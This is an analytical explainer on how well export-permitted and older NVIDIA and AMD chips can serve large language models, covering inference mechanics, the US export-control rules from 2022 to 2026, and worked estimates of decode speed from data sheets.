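# How well export-permitted and older AI chips run frontier models

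## The chips, and what running a large model asks of them

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Companies use them for training, which sets the numbers that make up a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to produce output. Inference for many users is also called serving. The American company NVIDIA makes most of the accelerators in data centers. US export controls on these chips date to October 2022, when Washington banned sales to China of any AI chip at least as capable as NVIDIA's A100 from 2020, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. NVIDIA later designed the H20 to comply with the limits then in force, but the US government has since required a license for that chip too.

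The H20 does arithmetic at about 15% of the speed of the H100, the chip it is based on, but reads its memory about 20% faster.

Which of those two numbers matters more depends on the job. A chip that trains leading models poorly can still run them well, and this may also be true of older chips such as the A100 and V100. If so, export controls based on training performance could leave a good deal of inference capacity within reach of states, companies, and conceivably an AI system acting outside human control.

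### From prompt to answer

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. It works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often words or parts of words. To produce a token, the accelerator multiplies the numbers that represent the text so far by the weights, layer after layer. The weights are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory packaged next to the processor, so the first constraint is how much HBM is available. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion parameters fills a terabyte, more than twelve times what an H100 holds. Operators split such a model across the eight accelerators of a server, called a node, or across several nodes.

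When a request arrives, the model first reads the whole prompt at once, in a phase called prefill. The chip fetches each weight once and uses it on thousands of tokens, so its arithmetic speed usually limits how fast prefill runs. Prefill largely determines the time to first token (TTFT), the wait between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the answer. For every token, the model also computes intermediate results, called keys and values, that it reuses when processing all later tokens. The chip keeps these in memory, in the KV cache, until the request ends.

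The model then writes its answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode. Each token depends on the one before it, so the chip cannot process them in parallel, as it does with a prompt. It has to fetch the weights and the KV cache again for every token, and with a single request it does only one multiplication and one addition per weight fetched. Moving data therefore takes most of the time, and decode speed is usually limited by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second a chip can read from its own memory. The average wait between two generated tokens is called time per output token (TPOT).

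A small example shows how much the two phases differ. It uses a model with 60 billion one-byte weights, which fits on either an H20 or an H100. It assumes both chips run at their rated peak, which no real chip quite does, and ignores the KV cache.

- Writing one token means reading 60 gigabytes. That takes 15 milliseconds on the H20 and 18 on the H100. The arithmetic takes under half a millisecond on either chip.
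- Reading a 4,000-token prompt means 480 trillion operations. That takes 1.6 seconds on the H20 and about a quarter of a second on the H100.

With one request per chip, the H20 is slightly faster at writing output but much slower at reading input. Commercial services run more than one request per chip, which complicates the comparison.

The H20's arithmetic units sit nearly idle during the 15 milliseconds it takes to read the weights. An operator can use that time by **batching**, which means generating tokens for many requests at once. One pass through the weights then serves every request in the batch, so total output rises with little added time. The batch size, or number of requests, is limited because each request adds its own arithmetic and its own KV cache to store and read. In this example, the arithmetic takes as long as the memory reads at a few dozen requests on the H20 and a few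 hundred on the H100. The difference comes from each chip's ridge point, the ratio of its arithmetic speed to its memory bandwidth. Larger batches also make each user wait longer, so the operator has to decide how much delay is acceptable.

*Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, serves its models on H20s in three tiers. On the cheapest tier, the company promises a first token within 2 seconds and at most 70 milliseconds per token after that, or about 14 tokens a second. On the best, it promises 1 second and 30 milliseconds, or about 33 tokens a second. Even 14 tokens a second is faster than most people read, but it is slow by commercial standards. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) cites industry experts who put normal commercial speed for a large model at anywhere from 70 tokens a second to somewhere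 in the 200s. Whether a chip runs a model well therefore depends on the speed required, and a person reading a chat reply may need much less speed than a program waiting on thousands of tokens of intermediate work.

**Mixture of experts.** Many large models use only some of their weights on each token. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, most of the weights belong to separate blocks called experts, and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. This reduces the arithmetic per token and, at small batch sizes, the bytes read per token. With a larger batch, the saving in bytes shrinks because different requests use different experts, so the chips end up reading most of them. All the experts still have to be in memory, since any of them may be needed next. The design suits a chip with plenty of memory and relatively little arithmetic throughput, such as the H20.

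**Quantization** stores each weight in fewer bits, which shrinks the model and speeds up decode because the chip has fewer bytes to read. It also introduces rounding error. NVIDIA says its 4-bit format often loses less than about 1% accuracy compared with 8 bits, with a memory footprint roughly 1.8 times smaller. Chips without 4-bit arithmetic can still benefit. IFP explains that NVIDIA's Hopper chips (the H100, H200, H800 and H20) can store weights in 4 bits and calculate in 8. This saves bandwidth and gives up only the extra arithmetic speed, which often wouldn't make decode faster.

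Smaller weights also leave more room for the KV cache. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro*, which covers running a 1.6-trillion-parameter Chinese model on H20s, gives the clearest figures. Moving the experts from 8-bit to 4-bit weights made room for 4.47 times as many cached tokens on two nodes. On 32 chips it made room for 1.71 times as many, because the experts already took up a smaller share of each chip's memory. Long prompts use more of the cache. With a context of a million tokens, one node of H20s had room for only one request, and two nodes had room for four.

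The same engineers found the two phases different enough to buy different hardware for each. They ran prefill on H20s with 96 GB of memory, because a prompt's cache does not stay there for long, and decode on the 141 GB version.

### Why training is different

Training resembles prefill on a much larger scale. The model processes whole passages at once, since the text it has to predict already exists, and then the chips run the calculation backwards to work out how each weight should change. Each fetched weight serves many tokens, so extra memory bandwidth helps little, and training slows in proportion to any shortfall in arithmetic speed. McGuire estimates that the computing power used for a frontier training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018.

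Training also depends on the links between chips. Each group of chips processes a different part of the data, and the groups must combine their corrections to the weights before the next step can begin. When a job uses tens of thousands of chips, a slow exchange delays all of them. One of the largest clusters, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 H100s and H200s and another 30,000 newer chips in June 2025, by IFP's count.

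Inference also needs links between chips, because chips that share a model have to pass partial results to one another in every layer, and a mixture-of-experts model sends tokens to whichever chip holds the right expert. But only a small group of chips has to exchange data. LMSYS reports high-throughput decoding of that 1.6-trillion-parameter model on groups of 16 and 32 H20s. A second group can serve other users without exchanging anything with the first. Someone with slow chips can therefore compensate by using more of them, up to a point, without wiring them all into one machine. That is much harder in training, which is the main reason a chip's value for training and its value for inference can differ so widely.

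### The specifications

Manufacturers often quote arithmetic speeds "with sparsity", a mode that skips zeros and doubles a chip's rated speed if half of the model's weights are zero in a fixed pattern. Large models in use rarely meet that condition. NVIDIA's page for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity, and the ordinary, or dense, figure is half that. Secondary sources sometimes mix the two. IFP's list of eight-chip servers gives the dense figure for the H200 but, judging by the arithmetic, the sparse one for the A100, which makes the older chip look twice as fast as it is. All speeds given below are dense figures.

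The other figures come from manufacturers where possible: NVIDIA (2018) for the V100, NVIDIA (2021) for the A100, and NVIDIA's product page for the H200. The A800 figures and the H800 link figures come from *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, a compilation by Chiao (2023). The rest of the H800 row and the figures for the 96 GB H20 come from the comparison that Zhang and colleagues published. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* gives the same H20 figures.

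| Chip | Year | 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | 8-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) | Lowest precision for fast arithmetic (above 1 bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 32GB | 2018 | 125 | none | 32 | 0.9 | 300 | 16-bit |
| A100 40GB | 2020 | 312 | 624 (integer) | 40 | 1.56 | 600 | 4-bit integer |
| A100 80GB | 2020 | 312 | 624 (integer) | 80 | 2.04 | 600 | 4-bit integer |
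| A800 80GB | 2022 | 312 | 624 (integer) | 80 | 2.04 | 400 | 4-bit integer |
| H800 | 2023 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 400 | 8-bit |
| H20 96GB | 2024 | 148 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 | 8-bit |
| H20 141GB | – | 148 | 296 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | 8-bit |
| AMD MI308 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 | 8-bit |
| H200 | 2024 | 989 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | 8-bit |
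| B300 | 2025 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 288 | 8.0 | 1,800 | 4-bit |

Some of these entries are less certain than they look. The bandwidth and speeds of the 141 GB H20 are calculated from ratios that LMSYS gives. The B300 has 1.67 times the H20's bandwidth and 45.6 times its peak arithmetic speed, with the B300 at 4 bits and the H20 at 8, so the H20 has 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth and performs 296 trillion operations per second. The B300's speeds are one-eighth of what NVIDIA lists for a board of eight, after halving for sparsity. Its 288 GB of memory is the chip's maximum, but NVIDIA's own DGX B300 server has 2.1 TB for eight chips, or a little over 260 GB each.

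The MI308 row is blank because reliable figures are hard to find for this chip, which AMD made for the Chinese market. AMD's product brief for the unrestricted MI300X, a related chip, lists 192 GB of memory and 5.3 TB/s of bandwidth. The table doesn't use those figures for the MI308 because AMD may have reduced either one when it cut the chip down for export.

For the A800 and H800, its first chips for China, NVIDIA slowed the links between chips but left arithmetic performance unchanged. For the H20, it instead cut most of the arithmetic performance, while keeping full-speed links and providing more memory than the H100 has. The main measure in the export rules, total processing performance, counts arithmetic, so it reflects that cut but not the H20's faster links or additional memory.

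The last column gives the smallest number format above one bit in which a chip's tensor cores, the units that do most of a neural network's arithmetic, can calculate. (The A100's tensor cores also have a 1-bit binary mode.) This format does not limit how small the stored weights can be. The V100's tensor cores calculate only in 16 bits, as a comparison from ALCF (2021), the supercomputing center at Argonne National Laboratory, shows, but software can store weights in 4 or 8 bits and expand them before the calculation. The A100 can calculate with 8-bit integers but lacks FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format in which developers now release some large models. Those models must be converted before an A100 can run them, which is mainly a software problem.

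### Open-weight models as stand-ins

The companies with the strongest closed models do not publish their models' sizes, so outsiders can't say how many H20s one would need. Public measurements come from open-weight models, which anyone can download. The most useful of these models for assessing the H20 is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek and tested by LMSYS. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, routes tokens among 384 experts, and comes in 8-bit and 4-bit versions. Earlier tests mostly used DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, less than half as many.

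DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights take about 1.6 TB at 8 bits and somewhat more than 0.8 TB with 4-bit experts. A node of eight 141 GB H20s has 1.13 TB of memory, which fits the version with 4-bit experts with a little room to spare, but not the 8-bit version. A node of eight 96 GB H20s has 0.77 TB, too little for either. Eight B300s can hold both.

A closed model could well be larger. If it had twice the parameters and used twice as many of them per token, each copy would need about twice as many chips to hold the weights. Users would not necessarily wait twice as long for each token, because the chips would read their shares of the weights at the same time, though the extra traffic between chips would add some delay. The operator's cost per token would roughly double. Not knowing a model's size therefore makes it harder to estimate how many copies a fleet can run than how fast each copy generates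 tokens.

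## Checking a chip against the export rules

Whether a buyer can legally get one of these chips depends on rules that have changed several times since 2022, each time altering what they measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, maintains a list of controlled goods, each with a code. AI chips for data centers come under 3A090, and servers containing them under 4A090. Anyone shipping a listed item to certain destinations needs a license. The rules also set whether officials start from approval, denial or case-by-case review when they consider an application.

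The export rules are strictest for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, known as Country Group D:5. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's guide to a rule since rescinded, lists 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of these places generally gets the same treatment wherever it takes delivery of the chips.

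### October 2022 and October 2023: arithmetic

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. Its total transfer rate to and from other chips, excluding memory, had to be at least 600 GB/s. The A100 met both, with 4,992 on the first and 600 GB/s from its NVLink connections alone.

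The rules restricted only chips that met both conditions, so NVIDIA needed its chips to miss only one. It cut the links on the A800 and H800 to 400 GB/s. Adding the PCIe connection to the host computer brings their totals to about 464 and 528 GB/s, both under the limit. NVIDIA didn't reduce the chips' arithmetic speed, so both remained strong at training.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the 3A090 entry and dropped link speed from it. The new version uses two numbers.

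**Total processing performance (TPP)** is a chip's peak dense speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as it does on data sheets. If a chip can calculate at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the resulting products.

**Performance density** is TPP divided by the chip's die area in square millimeters. Only logic dies made with non-planar transistors count toward the area. The main die of every chip in this comparison counts.

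A data-center chip comes under 3A090 if it fits any of these rows:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The density limits exist because a cap on TPP alone would be easy to evade. A company could make small, efficient chips, each below the cap, and buyers could combine many of them into a system as powerful as the one the rule was meant to stop. The density limits don't apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600. For chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming cards, 3A090 applies only at a TPP of 4,800 or more.

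An exporter could ship a chip in the lower band, 3A090.b, under a new license exception called Notified Advanced Computing after notifying the government in advance and getting its clearance. A data-center chip in 3A090.a needed a license, and officials reviewed applications for China with a presumption of denial.

As far as the list was concerned, a manufacturer could add as much memory capacity, memory bandwidth and link speed as it liked.

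### Four chips under the 2023 limits

The die areas below come from NVIDIA's published descriptions. The H20 and H200 use the same 814 mm² die as the H100.

| Chip | Calculation | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Result in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 × 16 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.45 | outside 3A090 |
| H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | outside 3A090 |
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 3A090.a |
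| H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |

**H20.** The calculation gives the same answer at 16 bits, because the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 32 points, or a little over 1%, below the 2,400 that would put it in 3A090.b. Because its TPP is above 1,600, the density bands also need checking, and its density of 2.91 is below the 3.2 threshold. The density is low because the die is large and its whole area counts, even though NVIDIA switched off much of the arithmetic hardware. With the same TPP on a die smaller than 740 mm², the H20 would have come under the rule.

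The A100's TPP is 4% above the 4,800 limit, which is enough to put it under the rule. Its density is also above the 5.92 limit. A version on the same die would have had to be about 2% slower to get under the density limit and 4% slower to get under both, and it would still have fallen under 3A090.b. The A800 has the same arithmetic speed as the A100, so the rule covered it too. The rule also covered the H800, because slower links no longer exempted a chip.

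The **V100** has a TPP of 2,000, which is just high enough for its density to matter under the rule. Its TPP is too low for the row that starts at 2,400, and its density of 2.45 is below the 3.2 required for the last row.

The H200's TPP is more than three times the limit. It equals the H100's, even though the H200 has 76% more memory and 43% more memory bandwidth. Those are large improvements for decode, but the 2023 measures don't reflect them.

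### December 2024: memory sold separately

The first control on memory bandwidth applied to components. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on certain high-bandwidth memory (Holland & Knight, 2024). The new paragraph, 3A090.c, covers stacks with a memory bandwidth density (bandwidth divided by area) above 2 GB/s per square millimeter.

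That limit is low enough to cover HBM3, the generation used on the H100. A stack of HBM3 provides about 819 GB/s from roughly 110 mm², or more than 7 GB/s per square millimeter. The control makes it harder for Chinese companies to build their own accelerators.

The license requirement for memory does not cover memory already packaged with a processor whose main function is computing. For about four months, a seller could therefore supply a Chinese company with an H20, which has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, without a license, but needed one to sell the same kind of memory on its own.

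### April 2025: memory bandwidth on the chip

In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA by letter that it would need a license to ship the H20 to China and the other D:5 countries. NVIDIA told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth, or a combination of the two. AMD's MI308 came under a similar requirement. The government can impose a requirement on a named company by letter without publishing a rule, and the 3A090 entry did not change.

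The letters aren't public, but they reportedly require a license for any chip that reaches 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of input and output bandwidth, or 1,700 GB/s for the two combined. Reuters reported in August 2025 that NVIDIA's next design for China, the RTX 6000D, had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, just under the first limit.

Checking the four chips against these limits requires a definition of input and output. The table uses the one BIS published in January 2026, which adds up both directions of every connection, including the one to the host computer. The host connection adds 32 GB/s to the V100's total, 64 GB/s to the A100's, and 128 GB/s each to the H20's and H200's.

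| Chip | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Input and output (GB/s) | Combined (GB/s) | Reported limits reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 900 | 332 | 1,232 | none |
| A100 40GB | 1,555 | 664 | 2,219 | memory, combined |
| A100 80GB | 2,040 | 664 | 2,704 | memory, combined |
| H20 96GB | 4,000 | 1,028 | 5,028 | memory, combined |
| H200 | 4,800 | 1,028 | 5,828 | memory, combined |

The H20 has nearly three times the permitted memory bandwidth, although its links stay just under the limit for links. The memory bandwidth limit is the only measure so far that targets what makes the chip good at decode. The H20 has less than half the A100's TPP but twice the memory bandwidth of even the higher-bandwidth A100, so the two measures rank the chips in opposite order.

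The V100 falls outside all of these limits by some margin, and it met neither condition of the 2022 rule. It is still controlled under a lower category, 3A991, which requires a license for destinations such as Iran, North Korea and Russia. A seller also needs a license to supply a company on the Entity List, the US list of restricted foreign organizations, and in many cases to supply a military user in China.

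One restriction depends on the size of the whole installation. Since 2022, sellers have needed a license for many chips, including those in the V100's category, if they know the chips are going into a supercomputer in China. The rules define a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 12,700 V100s would reach that level at NVIDIA's peak speeds, as would about 4,500 H20s at the 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second usually given for that chip. Operators have less need to put so many chips in one space for inference than for training a large model.

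### January 2026: licenses for the H200

The next rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), changed how officials review applications but did not change the list. A chip can now get a case-by-case review for export to China or Macau, instead of a presumption of denial, if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The bandwidth figure covers all of a chip's working memory, inside or outside its package, except memory reached over links already counted as interconnect.

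The rule gives two examples of eligible chips, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 is well within both limits. The MI325X is just under the TPP limit, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s by AMD's figures. The A100 is also within both limits, but NVIDIA's B300 exceeds them, with a TPP of at least 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s.

Meeting the numbers is only the start. The applicant has to show, among other things, that:

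- US customers will not face delays, and production for China will not take factory capacity from chips for the US;
- shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received of the same chip;
- the buyer will keep military and other prohibited users from gaining remote access;
- an independent laboratory in the US will test every shipment, though it may test a sample rather than each chip.

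The volume condition limits exports of a product to half of its US shipments, so a chip made for China and not sold in the US has a limit of zero. The H20 could hardly qualify on that basis, even though it is equal to or weaker than the H200 in every respect that matters here. But the H20's license requirement comes from a letter, not from the 3A090 entry, so it isn't clear whether this review policy applies to H20 applications.

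Two other conditions apply to models trained on the chips. A cloud provider may not transfer the weights of these models to users that the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees, and may not give prohibited users access to algorithms trained on the chips. Neither condition covers a model trained elsewhere and only run on the H200s. The separate ban on remote access for prohibited users still applies, and the rule's explanation mentions both inference and training in describing the cloud services that a buyer must control.

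The relaxation applies only to exports from the United States. Officials still apply a presumption of denial to chips shipped from other countries and to sales to a Chinese company's data center in, say, Malaysia.

### November 2026: chips rented abroad

For years, a Chinese company could avoid these questions by renting computing capacity. BIS concluded in a 2009 opinion that providing such capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014. A data center in a third country could therefore sell time on chips that its customer could not import.

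The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, narrows that opening. A seller needs a license if it knows that listed chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The data center's operator may also need a license if it begins providing that much computing power after the chips arrive. Officials review these applications case by case. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license.

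"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate TPP, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several linked ones combined, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator renting 700 H200s to a Chinese company would provide about 11.1 million units and stay below the threshold. Renting 800 would provide about 12.7 million and exceed it, even if the chips were split between two linked sites.

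Perkins Coie equated 790 million units, a quota in the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule, with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. At that ratio, 12 million units is about 760 chips. That is a small cluster for frontier training, but many more than the 16 or 32 chips on which engineers have run a very large model.

The threshold counts arithmetic only. An operator can therefore provide more memory bandwidth within it by choosing older chips:

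| Chip | Most chips within 12 million TPP | Total memory (TB) | Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 222 | 64 | 1,776 |
| H200 | 757 | 107 | 3,634 |
| A100 80GB | 2,403 | 192 | 4,902 |

The B300 row uses the chip's 4-bit speed, about 13,500 trillion operations per second, because that gives the highest TPP (54,000). For the same total TPP, the A100s have almost three times the B300s' memory bandwidth. But they would need far more space and electricity, and splitting a model across many slow chips adds time for moving data between them, so their practical advantage is smaller than the difference in bandwidth.

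The rule applies the same threshold to training and inference. Its summary mentions only the training of advanced models, but the explanation that follows refers to computing power for "training or running" them. An operator above the threshold can't avoid the requirement by promising that its customers will only run finished models. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments in its press release for the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

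The remote-access control has one exemption by use. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or posts for a social media feed, do not need a license. Much of that work is inference, but BIS judged that it does not pose the same threat to national security.

A separate part of the rule now requires a license to ship listed chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use the data center. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). This does not exempt a US company from the remote-access control when it serves Chinese customers from Malaysia.

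The export rules apply differently to chips in a US data center, because those chips have not left the country. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centers in the US and use them from abroad.

According to Morrison Foerster, the remote-access control covers chips under 3A090 (apart from separate memory), computers under 4A090, and related items that meet the same performance limits. The H20 and V100 fall into none of these categories, so a data center outside the D:5 countries with only V100s or H20s could serve Chinese customers without a license under this control, even if its total TPP were far above 12 million. The 2025 letter doesn't change that for the H20, since it concerns shipments to D:5 countries and to companies based there, not the rental of chips owned by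 someone else. In a mixed data center, shipping in even a few covered chips can trigger the control.

### Mistakes that change the answer

A chip that requires a license can still be exported if the government grants one, though people often describe the requirement as a ban. For the H200 in 2024, the requirement had nearly the same effect as a ban on sales to China, because officials presumed denial. In August 2025 the government began to grant licenses for some H20 sales, four months after the letter that many reports had called a ban, and since January 2026 it has been able to consider the H200 case by case. An analyst therefore needs to know both whether a chip requires a license and how officials are handling applications. Both can vary by destination. Under the 2023 rule, officials presumed approval for a controlled chip going to a country outside D:5 and Macau, unless the buyer belonged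 to a company based in Macau or a D:5 country.

Using sparse speeds can put a chip in the wrong category. The H20's advertised 8-bit speed with sparsity is 592 trillion operations per second, which would give a TPP of 4,736 and a density of 5.8 and place the chip in 3A090.b. Multiplying its dense 8-bit speed by 16 gives the same wrong result. For the H200, the sparse speed gives a TPP of 31,664, which would appear to rule out case-by-case review, even though BIS names the H200 as an example of a chip eligible for that review. This error doesn't affect the V100 because it has no sparsity mode.

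The 2023 limits in the 3A090 table are the easiest to look up, but they don't include every license requirement. NVIDIA has needed a license to send H20s to China since April 2025, even though the chip's total processing performance of 2,368 is below the table's 2,400 limit.

The shipment date also matters. The export controls did not require anyone to return A100s that had arrived before October 2022, or H20s delivered before the letters. For listed chips in third countries, however, Morrison Foerster notes that under the November 2026 rule a later change in use can trigger the license requirement, even if the current holder had no part in the original sale.

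## Estimating writing speed from a data sheet

Once an analyst knows which chips a buyer can get, they can use data sheets and simple arithmetic to make a first estimate of how fast the chips can generate text. Real systems fall short of this best-case estimate, sometimes by a factor of three or more. The estimate still shows which part of the hardware limits speed and which speeds no software could reach.

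### Operations per byte

Engineers call the method the roofline model. It starts from the **arithmetic intensity** of a piece of work, the number of operations the chip does for each byte it reads from memory. The chip can't work faster than its peak arithmetic speed, and it can't work faster than its data arrives. Its speed limit is therefore the lower of two numbers:

speed limit = min(peak arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

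Moving the bytes and doing the arithmetic take equal time at the ridge point. For an H20 with 96 GB, the ridge point is 74 operations per byte, which is 296 trillion operations per second divided by 4.0 trillion bytes per second. Below the ridge point, as *TileMaxSim* (2026) explains, the time depends on the number of bytes moved, while above it the time depends on the amount of arithmetic.

| Chip | Ridge point at 16 bits | Ridge point at 8 bits | Batch size that reaches it |
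|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 139 | none | 139 |
| A100 80GB | 153 | 306 (integer) | 153 |
| H20 96GB | 37 | 74 | 37 |
| H20 141GB | 31 | 62 | 31 |
| H100 | 295 | 591 | 295 |
| H200 | 206 | 412 | 206 |
| B300 | 281 | 563 | 281 |

The last column applies to a dense model, one that uses all its weights on every token. Each request in the batch adds two operations per weight. With 16-bit weights, that is one operation per byte, so the batch size equals the 16-bit ridge point. With 8-bit weights and 8-bit arithmetic, it is two operations per byte, so the batch size is half the 8-bit ridge point, which is the same number.

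These batch sizes are minimums because they don't account for the requests' KV caches, which lower the intensity. *CDLM* (2025) also puts the A100's ridge point at 153 and calculates that an ordinary language model stays well below it even with 128 requests.

The ridge points usually quoted for the H20 and A100, 74 and 153, are at different precisions. At 16 bits the gap is wider, 37 against 153. The A100 has about twice the H20's 16-bit speed and half its bandwidth. Among these chips, only the H20 is a decode specialist. The older V100 and A100 have roughly the same balance of compute and bandwidth as a general-purpose accelerator, at lower speeds.

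The same two specifications show where one chip overtakes another. At 8 bits, the H20 is faster than the H100 for work that needs fewer than about 88 operations per byte. Above 591 operations per byte, the H100 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20. At 16 bits, the H20 is faster than the A100 below about 73 operations per byte, and the A100 is twice as fast above 153.

### Counting the bytes in one step

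A frontier-sized model needs more than one chip, so the estimate depends on how the operator divides the work among the chips. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) works through a case modeled on a production cluster, with 16 H20s of 96 GB each in two nodes. The model resembles DeepSeek-V3.2, with 671 billion one-byte weights, of which it uses 37 billion per token. The cluster serves 64 requests at a time, each with 8,192 tokens of context, and each step produces one token per request.

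The weights come first. In each mixture-of-experts layer, every token goes to 8 of 256 experts. If the routing is even, the share of experts that a batch of B requests touches is

share = 1 − (1 − 8/256)^B

A single request uses 3% of the model's experts, 8 requests together use 22%, and 64 use 87%. Liu rounds this up and counts all the experts. Split across 16 chips, the full model is 41.9 GB per chip, which takes 10.5 ms to read at 4.0 TB/s.

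Arithmetic intensity rises slowly with batch size in mixture-of-experts models because a growing batch keeps bringing in new experts. *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026) reports that on an H100 running GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the tensor cores stayed under 16% busy until the batch per expert was large enough.

The KV cache takes 70 KB per token across the model's 61 layers, so a request with 8,192 tokens needs 0.58 GB and 64 such requests need 36.8 GB. Whether the 16 chips can split this evenly depends on the design of the model's attention, the part that looks back over earlier tokens. Attention runs as parallel units called heads, 128 of them here. In many models, each head or small group of heads has its own cache, so operators can divide the cache among the chips along with the heads. DeepSeek's design stores one compressed record per token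 that all the heads use, so its cache can't be divided by head.

Liu's first layout is **tensor-parallel**, meaning all 16 chips work on every request and each handles 8 of the 128 heads. Every head needs the whole compressed record, so every chip stores and reads the full 36.8 GB. Reading it adds 9.2 ms per step, almost as much as reading the weights, and brings the total memory-access time to 19.7 ms.

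### Arithmetic and network time

One step requires 14.2 trillion arithmetic operations: 4.7 trillion to multiply by the weights (two operations × 37 billion weights × 64 requests) and 9.4 trillion for attention over the long contexts. Sixteen H20s can do 4,736 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the arithmetic takes 3.0 ms.

Network time is the third part of the estimate. All the chips must add up their partial results twice in each layer, for 122 exchanges per step. Liu measured a fixed delay of 33 microseconds per exchange on the real cluster, which adds up to 4.0 ms per step. Moving the data takes another 4.9 ms at the measured rate of 43 GB/s, bringing the network total to 8.9 ms.

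Memory, arithmetic units and network can work at least partly at the same time. With perfect overlap, the step takes as long as the slowest of them, 19.7 ms. With no overlap, it takes the sum, 31.6 ms. Each of the 64 users would therefore get between 32 and 51 tokens per second. Ant Group's best service tier allows up to 30 ms per token, so this layout would need some overlap to meet that limit with 64 users.

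Even with perfect overlap, the arithmetic units would be busy for only 15% of the step. An H100 would finish the arithmetic in under half a millisecond, but the step wouldn't be shorter because memory would still limit its speed. NVIDIA's cut to the H20's arithmetic speed therefore has almost no effect on this workload.

### Room for requests

The alternative layout is **expert-parallel**. Each chip holds a sixteenth of the experts and its own copy of everything else, about 18 GB. It handles attention for its own share of the requests, four out of 64, and sends their tokens over the network to whichever chips hold the right experts. Liu's figures for the two layouts, in milliseconds per step, are:

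| 64 requests, 8K context | Tensor-parallel | Expert-parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 10.5 | 14.7 |
| Reading KV cache | 9.2 | 0.6 |
| Memory, total | 19.7 | 15.3 |
| Arithmetic | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Network | 8.9 | 10.7 |
| Step with perfect overlap | 19.7 | 15.3 |
| Step with no overlap | 31.6 | 28.9 |
| Most requests that fit | 70 | 644 |

The step times are close, but the last row differs by a factor of nine. Each chip has 96 GB of memory. In the tensor-parallel layout, the weights take 41.9 GB of it, and Liu's limits imply that software and working space take about 14 GB more. The remaining 40 GB holds the caches of 70 requests. Since all 16 chips hold the same 70 caches, the whole cluster is also limited to 70 requests at once.

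An expert-parallel chip has less room because its weights take 58.8 GB. The remaining 23 GB holds only about 40 requests, but each chip holds different requests, so the cluster can serve 644 at once.

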